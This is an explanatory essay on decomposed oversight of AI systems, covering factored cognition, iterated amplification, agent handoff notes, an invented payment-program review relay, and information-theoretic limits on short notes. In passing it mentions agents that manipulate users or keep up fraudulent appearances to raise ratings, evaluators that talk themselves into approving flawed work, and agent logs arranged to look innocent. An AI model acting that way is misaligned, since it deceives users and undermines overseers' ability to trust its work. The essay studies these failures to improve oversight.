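# What is lost when oversight passes between reviewers through written notes

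## Why oversight is divided among reviewers who start fresh

Decomposed oversight is a way of supervising AI systems in which different reviewers judge the separate steps of a large task and none of them sees the whole. The reviewers may be people or AI models. Each is a *fresh reviewer*, who has no memory of the earlier steps and knows only what somebody wrote down about them. AI safety researchers proposed this kind of oversight in the 2010s, hoping to train and check systems whose work would be too large or too hard for one person to assess. Engineers who build AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by running commands and using software) have since ended up with something similar because a model can take in only so much text at once.

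Suppose an AI agent has spent a night tidying a company's files, and someone has to decide whether it did anything it should not have. The *record* is the full original material under review. Here it is the log of everything the agent did; in other settings it could be a patient's chart or the text of a book. One reviewer reads the first half of the log and writes a *note*, the text that one reviewer leaves for the next. At the *handoff*, work and responsibility pass to a second reviewer, who finds in her half that the agent deleted a folder of invoices. The first half contains an email in which the owner asked for the folder to be deleted, so the deletion was not a fault. The email is part of the *context* of the step she is reviewing, meaning everything outside that step that would change a competent reviewer's judgement of it. If the note omits the email, she raises a false alarm. If the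 email had instead told the agent to keep the folder, the same omission could lead her to mistake a real fault for routine tidying.

### Work that one person cannot check

Training a machine learning system requires a signal of how well it is doing. A program can supply that signal for the game of Go, and a person can supply it for labelling photographs. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) described tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot perform these tasks or understand enough of the material to judge an agent that does. Waiting for results is possible in principle, but it may take years of growth figures to show whether an economic policy worked. People therefore usually rely on a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to go along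 with what they want. But a system under strong pressure to raise the proxy may learn to do so without giving people what they want. In the paper's example, an agent that maximises user satisfaction might keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings.

Even much simpler jobs already take effort to check. In a 2026 engineering post, the AI developer Anthropic described a single agent that built a program for making video games from a one-sentence request. The screens looked about right at first, but the characters in the game didn't respond to the controls. Nothing on the screen showed where the fault was, so the engineer had to go through the code to find it. A person can do that for one program, or perhaps ten, but probably not for many more.

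### Factored cognition

If one person cannot judge the work, perhaps many people can, each taking a piece. Ought, a research non-profit in San Francisco, studied this idea under the name *factored cognition*. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that any cognitive task can be broken into *self-contained steps* of about ten minutes each, which a person can judge correctly without knowing the rest of the task. Ought's *Factored Cognition* is more cautious and leaves open whether people can solve difficult problems by combining "small and mostly context-free contributions" from individuals who do not know the big picture. The word "mostly" is important because any context a step does need must still reach the reviewer.

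In Ought's thought experiment, someone has a computer and fifteen minutes to answer a question (the ten-minute figure comes from Ought's later experiments). She can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of herself, who are as capable and motivated as she is and also have fifteen minutes each, but who run so fast that their answers arrive immediately. This gives her about 25 hours of thought. If every copy has 100 assistants of its own, the total passes 2,500 hours, and one more layer brings it to roughly 250,000 hours, or 29 years of continuous thought.

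The arithmetic doesn't show how much of that time would be useful. A person who works on one problem for a month spends much of it learning, and by the last day knows things that would take far longer than fifteen minutes to explain. It isn't obvious that a thousand newcomers could replace that person.

### HCH and iterated amplification

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2018 paper, named the unlimited version of this arrangement HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies, without end.

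Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses the multiplication 351 × 5,019 as an example. The person at the top might ask one copy for 300 × 5,019 and another for 50 × 5,019, and keep 1 × 5,019 for herself. The first copy, who has never seen the number 351, asks a further copy for 3 × 5,019, gets back 15,057, adds two zeros and returns 1,505,700. The second copy returns 250,950. The person at the top adds these to 5,019 and gets 1,761,669.

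Arithmetic suits the scheme because 3 × 5,019 has the same answer whatever it is used for. Most judgements about the world depend more on their purpose. Christiano and colleagues sketch how a tree of helpers might compare two designs for a public transit system. Separate branches compare usefulness, compare cost and look for risks, and each branch splits again, down to questions such as how average waiting times differ. Some of these steps look self-contained, such as estimating construction costs from comparable projects. But a helper who must say which routes serve people well needs to know whom the city most wants to serve, and one who weighs present costs against future ones needs to know how much weight the city gives to the future. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that combining the answers takes value judgements, and producing many of the answers further down the tree seems to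 take them too.

Nobody can run HCH, because the number of copies grows exponentially. *Iterated amplification* is Christiano's proposal for training an AI model to approximate it. A human expert, $H$, takes a question, thinks of sub-questions that would help, puts them to copies of the model, $X$, and writes an answer using their replies. The expert and the copies form a system called $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$. The model then trains on that system's answers until it can produce similar ones directly, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. At first $X$ answers at random and the expert has to ignore it, so it learns to answer only the simple questions that the expert can answer alone. Once it can answer those, the expert can use it to help with slightly harder ones. Each round needs only one layer of sub-questions, but if all goes well, the final model approximates the answers that an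 exponentially large team of copies of $H$ would have given.

The 2018 paper includes a test on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a network. Learning the puzzles from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Amplification reached similar accuracy with between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the expert, though training was somewhat slower. This is good evidence that the training loop is stable but weak evidence about people, because a hand-written program played the expert. The authors say the results don't show whether humans can split up interesting real tasks. The puzzles also involved answering questions rather than judging work, and the messages between steps were short strings of exact symbols, so no meaning could be lost in the wording.

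### Relays and trees

HCH is a *tree*: a question splits into sub-questions, different people answer them separately, and someone combines the answers. In a *relay*, reviewers work one after another, each continuing from the last one's note. Ought calls the two recursion and iteration, and writes a relay of three workers as

$$f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, \text{“init”})))$$

The innermost worker goes first. She receives the problem $x$, the information that two more turns remain, and an empty starting answer. Her partial answer goes to the second worker along with $x$, and the second worker's goes to the third. The third worker knows about the first two turns only from the partial answer she receives, including its notes. She has a single turn to read it, make progress and write her own. Because reading and writing take up part of each turn, a relay of forty short turns contains much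 less than forty turns of work.

Workers lack different information in the two arrangements. In Ought's relay, every worker sees the original question but lacks the history of what her predecessors tried, what they ruled out and how sure they were. In a tree, a worker near the bottom may see a clear sub-question and have no idea what it is for. Ought built an app to try out each arrangement with volunteers. One enforced a tree of questions, and the other gave each person ten minutes before passing the notes on.

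A tree made of real people is likely to contain relays. Someone who has asked a sub-question must wait for the answer, and if she keeps thinking while she waits, she works for longer than her fifteen minutes. Ought's preferred fix was to let a different person pick up the question when the answer arrived. This loses whatever the first person had in her head. Ought judged that loss "probably acceptable if we allow workers to add notes to the workspace", but the taxonomy does not test whether it is.

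### The case for short, fresh steps

One reason to accept such losses is the difficulty of collecting training data. It is easy to record thousands of people working for a quarter of an hour, but close to impossible to do so for ten years. The only concrete way Ought knew to turn thinking into training data was to record people deliberating through explicit actions in narrow contexts. Christiano and colleagues add that splitting a question and combining the answers must be easier than solving it unaided, so a model should need fewer examples to learn to do this.

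Short steps are also easier to inspect. If a worker carries a hunch from one step to the next, it influences the outcome and no one else can see it. When each step has a fresh worker, anything passed between steps must be written down. The primer that accompanies Ought's *Factored Cognition* connects this with "process-based" systems, in which people supervise the individual steps of reasoning as well as the result. But in iterated amplification the steps exist only during training, and the finished model may reach its answers in a quite different way. Steps that each look fine can also go wrong in combination. Ought warned that when no one sees the whole task, some failures might go unnoticed even though no worker did anything that looked like a mistake within their own step.

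The remaining reason is independence. A reviewer who has spent hours building up a conclusion is badly placed to doubt it. Anthropic found a similar problem in AI agents, which confidently praised their own work even when a human could see it was mediocre. Making a separate evaluating agent sceptical was far easier than making the first agent critical of itself. Even so, the separate evaluator at first found real faults and then talked itself into approving the work, and it took several rounds of rewriting its instructions before its grades seemed reasonable. So a fresh start removes the attachment to earlier reasoning but not the biases the two agents share. This evidence is one engineer's account of building a system, not a controlled experiment, but it does concern judging. The evaluator could also open the finished program and click through it. An evaluator with only a note about the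 program would have been just as independent but much less well informed.

### The same arrangement in current AI systems

An AI model works within a *context window*, a fixed limit on the amount of text it can take in at once. A long job produces more text than the window holds. Anthropic reports that models tend to lose coherence as the window fills, and that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 would begin wrapping up early as it approached what it took to be the limit. Anthropic addressed this by clearing the window and starting a fresh agent with a structured handoff, a file that set out the state of the work and the next steps. Summarising the earlier history in place, which engineers call compaction, was not enough for that model.

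Osmani's *Long-running Agents* describes the simplest version, known as the Ralph loop. A short script repeatedly picks the next unfinished task from a list, calls an agent with the task and any standing notes, runs some tests, and appends what happened to a progress file, which serves as the written note between runs. More elaborate systems divide the work by role as well as by time. In Anthropic's 2026 design, a planning agent expands a brief request into a specification, a second agent builds the program, and a third tests it. The agents communicate by writing files for one another. The engineer kept the planner away from fine technical detail, reasoning that a mistake there would spread to everything built on it. Before each stage, the builder and the tester also had to agree in writing on what would count as finished; for one stage, the agreement listed 27 criteria.

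Some of this is already out of date. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up early, so Anthropic dropped the resets and ran the agents in one continuous session with compaction. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the build into stages and ran the evaluator only once, at the end. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* concludes more generally that the software around a model encodes assumptions about what the model cannot do on its own, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve.

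Handoffs that exist only to get around a small context window seem to address a temporary weakness of the technology, but that explanation is less convincing for other handoffs. The simplified system kept both the planner and the evaluator, and the evaluator was still worth using on tasks at the edge of what the model could do alone. *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (Martin, 2026) lists independent verification and repairable memory among the things that long-running agents need besides a capable model. Better models also get longer and harder jobs, while the people accountable for the results can read no faster than before.

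### Doing a task in steps and judging one in steps

Most of these systems divide the work of doing a task, while oversight consists of judging. The two place different demands on a note, though the difference hardly matters in theory, since HCH would answer "How good is this design?" the same way it would answer a multiplication problem. Someone who takes over a half-built program can inspect the program itself, and a failed test may well reveal an error in the note. The reviewer of the deleted invoices has no such check, because her verdict would look the same whether or not an email was missing from the file.

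Doing and judging have also been tested separately. Ought's ten-minute relays tested doing by having people write programs. In an experiment on judging by Ought (2020), each participant saw only one step of an argument about a film review and estimated how likely it was to hold. Good results on programs carry over to judging only where the judging step has a check as clear as a failed test, and many judging steps have no such check.

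## What a reviewer knows that a note does not say

A note can lead its reader to the wrong verdict even if every sentence in it is true. An *omission* is a relevant fact in the record that is missing from the note. A *distortion* is a statement in the note that differs from the record in content or in certainty. These categories are fairly coarse, and it helps to know what kind of information was lost, because a reviewer can recover from some losses much more easily than from others.

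### Three reviewers and a payment program

Take an invented case. An online shop charges its customers through a bank. Now and then the bank doesn't reply to a charge, and the shop's program cancels the order. The owner asks an AI agent to make the program try again. Three people then review the agent's work in a relay. Ines reads the log of how the agent did the job, Tom reads the code, and Ruth reads the release settings and decides whether the change goes live. These are the entries that matter in Ines's part of the record:

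1. The owner's request. The shop loses about forty orders a week because the bank does not reply.
2. A message from the finance manager. Losing an order is a nuisance, but the shop must never charge a customer twice.
3. The bank's manual. Every charge carries a reference number. If a second charge arrives with the same number, the bank treats it as a repeat and takes no more money. The bank forgets each number after 24 hours.
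4. The agent's first attempt. Before trying again, the program asked the bank whether the original charge had gone through. The bank sometimes answered no when it had in fact taken the money, and in a test the program charged a customer twice.
5. The agent's final version. Every retry carries the original reference number, because the bank may have taken the money even though its reply never arrived.
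6. The tests. The agent simulated 200 failures and saw no double charges. It added that it had tested against an imitation of the bank and could not confirm that the real one handles repeats in the same way.

Ines writes this note:

> The agent made the program retry a charge when the bank does not reply. Retries reuse the original reference number, and 200 tests produced no double charges. The change is safe.

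Tom finds that the code does what Ines described. He adds a line confirming this and passes her note on unchanged. Ruth's part of the record contains a timetable, under which the program retries after one minute, one hour and 48 hours. It also contains a request from the accounts department for each retry to have its own reference number, so that the reports are easier to read.

A reviewer who had read everything would reject the 48-hour retry, because by then the bank would no longer have the number and could take the money again. She would also turn down the accounts department's request and ask the bank how its real system handles repeats. Ruth sees nothing wrong with the timetable or the request, so she approves both and releases the change.

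### Six kinds of loss

Several things went missing at once, so suppose instead that Ines had written a much fuller note and left out only one thing.

If Ines leaves the 24-hour limit out of her note, Ruth approves the 48-hour retry. Ruth knows that the bank ignores repeats, so a last try two days later looks routine to her. Ines could easily have thought the limit trivial, since nothing in her part of the record took longer than a few minutes.

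If the note leaves out the reason for reusing the number, the accounts department's request looks harmless, and Ruth grants it because she assumes that no reply means no payment. A sharp reader might infer the reason from the bank's rule about repeats, but nobody could deduce the 24-hour limit.

If the note mentions the limit but leaves out the failed attempt, Ruth correctly blocks the 48-hour retry. But she sends the work back with the suggestion that the program ask the bank whether the first charge went through. The idea is sensible, but the agent has already tried it and charged a customer twice.

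Ines may leave the doubt about the imitation bank out of her note, which is an omission, or she may write "The change is safe" when the agent claimed only that it passed some tests, which is a distortion. Either way, Ruth releases the change without making a phone call that might have stopped it.

Suppose next that the note leaves out the finance manager's message, which gave the standard for judging the change. Ruth understands how the 48-hour retry could charge someone twice, but she thinks losing forty orders a week is worse than refunding a few customers, so she approves it. More facts about the program or the bank would not correct her, because she is mistaken about what matters to the shop. Helpers near the bottom of a tree, such as the one comparing transit routes, are especially likely to lack this kind of standard.

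The last thing lost is knowledge that Ines could not have written down. She has worked on payment systems for years, and something about how the agent handled time made her uneasy, though she found nothing wrong and couldn't say why. If she had gone on to the settings, she would have turned to the timetable first. Ruth has every fact Ines could have written down, including the 24-hour limit, but the settings run to several hundred lines and she reads them all with the same moderate attention, so she may well miss the one that matters.

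### Conclusions in place of evidence

The sentence "The change is safe" is an example of what March and Simon (1993) called *uncertainty absorption* in *Organizations*, a classic of organisation theory first published in 1958. People draw a conclusion from evidence and then pass on the conclusion instead of the evidence. Ines still has the uncertainty, or had it when she was reading, but Ruth can't see it.

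Writers often have decent motives for leaving out how uncertain they are. According to *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, some experts believe that stating their uncertainty would suggest more precision than they have. The people who depend on them must then guess how strong the evidence is, and may guess wrong.

Absorbing uncertainty is also much of the point of dividing up work. *The Communicative Constitution of the World* (Grothe-Hammer, 2022) sets out the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's view that organisations depend on people accepting earlier decisions as premises for later ones. Every decision passes over alternatives, so in principle anyone can reopen it, but people could not manage anything as complex as air travel or modern medicine if they kept doing so. If Tom reread everything Ines had read, the shop would gain little from splitting the review. It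 is hard for a reviewer to know which uncertainties to settle on the spot and which to hand on.

Putting a number on the conclusion doesn't show where the doubt lies. If Ines had written that she was 95% sure, Ruth still wouldn't have known that the other 5% concerned the real bank, or that a phone call could settle it. In *A Framework for Heuristic Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Cohen and Grinberg proposed a more useful approach for computer programs that reason, in which each hypothesis is kept with a record of the reasons for believing or disbelieving it. They called this record an endorsement, by analogy with a bureaucracy in which each official must endorse a piece of work before it moves to the next stage. For the payment program, it might read "passed 200 tests, all against an imitation of the bank". That is about as short as what Ines wrote, and it would probably have changed Ruth's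 decision.

### What the writer and reader share

Ines left some things out because she thought they were obvious. The psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, would describe this as a mistake about *common ground*, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people share and believe they share. People constantly check and extend it in conversation, which Clark and Brennan call grounding. In one of their recorded examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers no. On their account, Alan hadn't managed to ask his question until Barbara showed that she had understood it.

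A contribution to a conversation has two phases. One person presents something, and the other accepts it by giving evidence that they have understood. A nod or a relevant reply may be enough. When exact wording matters, people do more. In one set of British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated the telephone number back to the operator over 70% of the time. The aim is for both people to believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes".

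The writer of a handoff note usually gets no evidence that the reader has understood it. Clark and Brennan list eight features of a medium that affect grounding, the process by which people establish that they understand each other. These include whether the two people can see each other and whether a message arrives as its author produces it. Letters and email have only two of the eight features, which let the writer revise before sending and the reader reread. For a telephone number, those two may outweigh the rest. But the reader has to imagine the context in which the writer wrote, and misunderstandings are harder to correct. In a relay of AI reviewers, correcting them may be impossible if the earlier reviewer's session has ended and nobody has kept its working history.

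Rereading doesn't help someone who doesn't know she has misunderstood. Clark and Brennan give the example of a father teaching a five-year-old to work a machine. The boy may be satisfied that he understands an instruction while his father still has doubts and keeps testing him. Ruth likewise finds the note perfectly clear, but Ines isn't there to check. If she were, a single question from Ruth about the timetable might show her the problem.

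The note's purpose also matters. Ines wrote her four sentences for Tom, who had to compare the code with a description, and they were enough for that. The same sentences then went to Ruth, who had a different decision to make. Clark and Brennan studied conversation, not reviewers, so their account explains why notes fail but doesn't show how often.

### Tacit knowledge and Naur's argument

Better writing habits could deal with much of this, but perhaps not with Ines's unease about the log. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge *tacit*. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example that we can recognise one face among thousands without being able to say how. He also noted that the police could draw out some of this knowledge by having witnesses pick out noses and mouths from a collection of pictures. So a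 person who cannot describe something may still be able to convey a good part of it with the right tools, though a paragraph of free text is probably not one of them.

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, made the most detailed case that written material cannot carry this sort of knowledge. Peter Naur was a Danish computer scientist, and he took his idea of a "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program knows which part of the world each piece of the program corresponds to, why each piece is the way it is, and how to fit in a new demand. Naur's argument runs roughly as follows:

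1. The world changes, so people will need to modify any program they go on using.
2. A programmer can usually make a given modification in many ways that all work. Some fit the program's design, while others are patches that gradually ruin it.
3. To find a way that fits, the programmer must see how the new demand resembles something the program already does.
4. Nobody can reduce that resemblance to rules or criteria, any more than the resemblance between faces, tunes or the tastes of wines.
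5. Documents therefore cannot contain the whole theory, and new programmers must get it by working closely with people who have it.

Naur concludes that rebuilding a program's theory from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible". He calls a program dead once the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs and produces useful results. In his view, a new team would do better to throw away the old program text and solve the problem afresh.

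His main evidence is the case of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Group A wrote it, and group B set out to extend it for a slightly larger language. Group B had the annotated program, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from group A. Even so, in several major cases it proposed additions that would have wrecked the design. Group A saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions that used what was already there. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it useless.

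Naur's other case is a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines of code. The programmers who had worked on it for years diagnosed faults from their own knowledge and the annotated program, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help. Programmers who ran the system at particular sites had documentation and full guidance from the producer, yet they regularly got stuck on problems that the first team solved easily.

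Most of this evidence concerns doing and continuing work. But group A was judging work when it reviewed group B's proposals, and it caught faults that group B had missed. Group B had all the documents, which is close to the full record, so this is more worrying for decomposed oversight than a failure caused by a bad note would be. If Naur is right, Ruth would not be quite in Ines's position even if she were given everything Ines read.

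There is good reason to doubt that he is entirely right. The documentation discussed at length the facilities that group B failed to use, so group B either did not absorb what was written or did not see that it applied. That is a serious problem for anyone who relies on notes, but it doesn't show that nobody could have expressed the knowledge.

Premise 4 also does not adequately support premise 5. People may still be able to teach by example what they cannot state as a rule, and examples can be written down. Engineers have built software that recognises faces by training it on photographs, without supplying the criteria. But such training takes many examples, so this objection is stronger for a thick file of past cases than for a half-page note.

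Naur calls revival strictly impossible, but then adds that it is "at best costly" and may produce a theory that differs from the original. This implies that a new team can build some theory from the documents, and a different theory may be good enough. The software researchers Barn and Clark argue that a program may have several theories, and that it must be possible to state them independently of the program. A reviewer's theory of the payment program need not match the agent's, as long as she reaches the right verdict about the timetable. Anthropic's agents, which continued half-built programs using the code and a handoff file, also seem to have rebuilt enough of a theory to do so.

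The evidence is thin as well. Naur relied on his own experience and on what people involved had told him. In the same paper he dismisses published success stories about programming methods because nobody had run controlled experiments, but his own two cases were not controlled experiments either. They suggest that documents often fail to convey a program's theory and that contact with people who have it helps a great deal, but they do not support his claim that conveying it through documents alone is impossible.

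### The central argument against decomposed oversight

The case for worrying about notes does not need anything as strong as Naur's conclusion. It needs only this:

1. Some judgements depend on facts scattered through the record.
2. The fresh reviewer has only the note, along with her own part of the record.
3. The writer of the note cannot tell which facts will matter later.
4. So some judgements go wrong that a reviewer of the whole record would get right.

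Scattered facts stop being a problem if someone divides the work so that related facts reach the same reviewer. In the payment case, giving Ruth the bank's manual along with the timetable would have been enough. The factored cognition hypothesis is that work can be divided this way, into self-contained steps. However, whoever divides the work must already know that the manual bears on the timetable. Such connections are easy to see in arithmetic, but finding them in a long log that nobody has read yet may take most of the understanding that the review was supposed to produce.

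A shop can make the second premise false by letting Ruth open the full record or ask Ines questions. That would help a lot with doubts she knows she has, but less with the 24-hour limit, because nothing in her note or settings suggested there was a limit to look up.

The premise that a writer cannot tell what the reader will need is probably the weakest as stated. Writers can often make a good guess, and they don't need to foresee the exact fact. If Ines had known that the next decisions concerned timing, she would have looked for anything to do with time. A form with fields for known limits and failed attempts could prompt her for some of what Ruth needs, and a longer note would make her guesses matter less. The problem remains for cases that no one expected. Clark and Brennan observed that speakers sometimes don't know enough about their listener to choose adequate words. One speaker, trying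 to pick out an abstract figure, called it "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a questioning tone that invited the listener to object. Ines can write a question mark in her note, but she won't hear Ruth's objection in time to respond.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion depends on two further assumptions, one of which is that the fresh reviewer can't make up for the missing fact. An experienced payments engineer might know that banks tend to forget reference numbers, or might distrust any retry after two days and ask for evidence. General knowledge and caution can both substitute for missing context, although a reviewer who is cautious about everything will block a lot of good work.

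The other assumption is that a reviewer of the whole record would get the answer right. She might read the 24-hour limit on Monday and the timetable on Thursday and never connect them. By then she might also have grown attached to the view that the agent is reliable, and that risk is one reason for using fresh reviewers. Notes will cause some errors, but it doesn't follow from this argument that they cause more than they prevent, and for a log of a million lines there is no reviewer of the whole record to compare them with.

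## How much a short note can carry in principle

Ines could easily have written a better note, but it is harder to say how much better, or whether for some records no note below a certain length is adequate. Information theory and computer science give exact answers for simplified cases, in which the record is a list of yes-or-no facts or a series of coin tosses and every reviewer follows instructions perfectly. These results are theorems and don't measure how real reviewers perform. Most of them concern reaching a correct verdict, so they are more relevant to judging work than to doing it.

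### A note adds no evidence

Information theorists measure information in bits. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. The *mutual information* $I(T;R)$ between the truth $T$ and the record $R$ is the number of bits by which reading the record reduces a reader's uncertainty about the truth, on average. If someone writes a note $N$ using the record and nothing else, then

$$I(T;N) \le I(T;R)$$

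According to the *data-processing inequality*, a note made from the record cannot hold more information about the truth than the record does, and a second note made from the first cannot hold more than the first. Once Ines has left out the 24-hour limit, Tom cannot restore it by thinking harder about her note. He would need other evidence, such as his own part of the record or something he knows about the bank.

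A short note can keep everything important without violating the inequality. Suppose the record lists 1,000 independent tosses of a coin, and the question is how strongly the coin favours heads. The number of heads answers this as well as the full list does, and takes about 10 bits to write down instead of 1,000. But if somebody later asks whether the 412th toss was heads, the number of heads is almost useless.

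The inequality also doesn't account for the reader's time. Ruth may well do better with a page of notes than with a log she has no time to read, even though the log contains more information.

### When the writer does not know the question

Computer scientists call the problem of the 412th toss INDEX, and Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, treats it as one of the field's standard hard problems. Alice holds a list of $n$ yes-or-no facts. Bob needs one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. She sends him a single message, and he has to work out the fact he needs from that message alone.

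Suppose the facts are independent, each is equally likely to be yes or no, and Bob may be wrong with probability at most $e$ whichever fact he needs. The length $L$ of the message, in bits, must then satisfy

$$L \ge (1 - H(e))\,n, \qquad H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

Here $H(e)$ is the *binary entropy*, the uncertainty that remains about a yes-or-no fact when someone's best guess is wrong with probability $e$. It is 0 when the guess is always right and 1 when it is no better than a coin toss. For 1,000 facts and a 10% error rate, $H(e)$ is about 0.469, so Alice needs at least 531 bits. The minimum falls to about 189 bits at a 25% error rate and rises to about 919 at 1%.

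The proof is short. Ambainis, Nayak and colleagues, in *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata*, give a version that runs roughly as follows:

1. Before the message arrives, Bob has one bit of uncertainty about each fact, and $n$ bits in total.
2. After reading it, he can name any fact with error at most $e$. At most $H(e)$ bits of uncertainty remain about each fact, and so at most $nH(e)$ about the whole list.
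3. The message has therefore removed at least $n - nH(e)$ bits of uncertainty.
4. A message of $L$ bits can remove at most $L$ bits of uncertainty, so $L$ is at least $(1-H(e))n$.

Clever wording cannot get around this limit. Ambainis and colleagues also constructed a code that comes close to it, needing about 70 extra bits for 1,000 facts. Alice and Bob share a long list of sample records, chosen so that every possible record closely resembles one of them. Alice sends the number of the nearest sample, with some scrambling so that the errors fall evenly across the facts. A much cruder method is to copy out 800 of the facts and let Bob guess the other 200, which also gives 10% errors on average. Even ideal coding makes the note only about a third shorter than that. Ashwin Nayak proved in 1999 that the same limit holds for messages written in quantum bits, as Lin (2025) recounts in *Getting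 almost all the bits from a quantum random access code*.

If Bob speaks first, he needs about 10 bits to say which of the 1,000 facts he wants, Alice needs 1 bit to answer, and he is never wrong. With a million facts, the exchange takes 21 bits, compared with at least 531,000 when he can't ask. But this requires Bob to know which fact he needs, and Ruth didn't know there was a time limit to ask about.

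A writer who can partly predict the question can shorten the note by preserving the facts most likely to be needed more reliably than the rest. According to *Quantum Proofs for Classical Theorems* (2009), the limit also holds when error rates differ between facts, and a fact with error rate $e_i$ adds $1-H(e_i)$ bits to the minimum length. Alice could keep the 100 facts she thinks most important at 1% error, for about 92 bits, and the other 900 at 40% error, for about 26. Keeping all 1,000 at 1% error would take about 919 bits, so she saves a lot of space if she chose the right hundred. If the question concerns one of the other facts, as when a night doctor on a hospital ward meets a problem nobody predicted at handoff, the reader does little better than a coin toss.

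Many verdicts also depend on several facts at once. If a note leaves an independent 10% chance of error on each of seven facts, the reader gets all seven right only 48% of the time. *A Hypercontractive Inequality for Matrix-Valued Functions with Applications to Quantum Computing* (2007) proves a limit for this harder task, in which the reader must be able to recover any $k$ of the $n$ facts together.

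INDEX applies directly to relays. Suppose a program reads a long stream of data once, with little memory. One person could run it on the first half and hand the contents of its memory to a second person, who runs it on the rest. Those contents are the only message between them, so the program needs at least as much memory as the shortest message that would suffice. *Cores Characterize the One-Pass Streaming Complexity of CSPs* (2026) still relies on this argument, and *Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) uses INDEX to study transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

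The practical importance of this limit depends on the size of the record. In ordinary computer text, 531 bits is 66 characters, less than a line, so a page of notes about 1,000 facts has more than enough room. But the minimum grows in proportion to the record. A log containing ten million facts that somebody might ask about would need a note of about 660,000 characters, roughly the length of a novel.

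Real facts are also more predictable than coin tosses. If 99% of the entries in a log are harmless, a reviewer with no note can call every entry harmless and be wrong only 1% of the time. But she will miss every fault, so the average error rate is a poor measure for oversight. A note could list ten bad entries out of 1,000 in about 100 bits, well below the INDEX minimum. But the writer has to recognise them as bad, and for something like the deleted invoices, she may need an email from a part of the log she never saw.

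### Many reviewers with the same instructions

Things look more hopeful when everybody knows the question from the start. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, studied what amounts to a relay with a single yes-or-no question and an unlimited supply of evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and both are equally likely at the outset. Each reviewer sees the previous reviewer's note and one new toss, then passes on one of $m$ possible notes. Every reviewer follows the same rule. Someone who could see all the tosses would become as certain as she liked, but the long-run error of the relay cannot fall below

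$$\frac{1}{1 + g^{(m-1)/2}}$$

Here $g$ is the largest likelihood ratio divided by the smallest. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Heads is 1.5 times as probable with the first coin as with the second, and tails is two thirds as probable, so $g$ is 2.25.

| Possible notes | Bits per note | Lowest long-run error |
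|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 40% |
| 4 | 2 | about 23% |
| 8 | 3 | about 5.5% |
| 16 | 4 | about 0.2% |

An endless line of reviewers who can choose between only two possible notes does no better than one person who sees a single toss. With eight possible notes, the reviewers do about as well as one person who sees sixty tosses.

Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, explain where the limit comes from. The notes can be ordered from "probably tails" to "probably heads" by how many times more often each one turns up in the long run with the heads coin than with the tails coin. This ratio can grow by at most a factor of $g$ from one note to the next. Eight notes have seven gaps between them, so the ratios at the two ends differ by a factor of at most $2.25^7$, or about 292. If the rule treats the two coins alike, the top note can favour heads by at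 most 17 to 1, and the bottom note can favour tails by the same amount. Even at those odds, the chance of error is about one in eighteen.

The best rules resemble a counter that moves up for heads and down for tails. At either end, though, a reviewer who sees a contrary toss usually ignores it and moves back only occasionally, by lottery. The rarer these moves are, the closer the relay gets to the limit. Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, found that for any number of possible notes there are problems where every rule without chance is barely better than guessing, while a rule with chance and only two possible notes is almost always right. Hellman (1972) proved in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* that for any one problem, a fixed number of extra bits makes up for the missing lottery, so the lottery matters less as notes get longer.

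The theorem's formula gives a positive minimum only if no piece of evidence is close to conclusive. If a faulty agent will eventually do something that a sound agent never does, $g$ is infinite and the minimum falls to zero. The two notes "fault found" and "nothing so far" are then enough. A relay can look for an unmistakable fault with almost no memory, but has much more trouble adding up many weak signs of one.

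Short notes are less useful when faults are rare. If only 1% of coins are bad, the theorem's condition on prior probabilities fails when there are six or fewer possible notes. The rule with the fewest errors is then to ignore every toss and call the coin good, which is right 99% of the time but never catches a bad coin.

Hellman and Cover also assumed that the tosses are independent and all come from the same coin, which poorly describes the log of an agent that might arrange it to look innocent. *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2026) extends the result to evidence chosen by an adversary within set limits. Its formula replaces $g$ with a worst-case value and determines the best achievable error to within the effect of allowing one more possible note.

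### Letting the rule depend on position

The remaining condition is that everyone follows the same rule. Thomas Cover had already shown in 1969 that the minimum error disappears without it. As Berg and colleagues describe, he divided the line of reviewers into blocks, with reviewers in alternate blocks looking for an unbroken run of heads or an unbroken run of tails. The note records only the current guess and whether the run in the present block is still unbroken, so it has four possible values. If the run lasts for the whole block, the guess changes to match it. Otherwise the guess stays the same.

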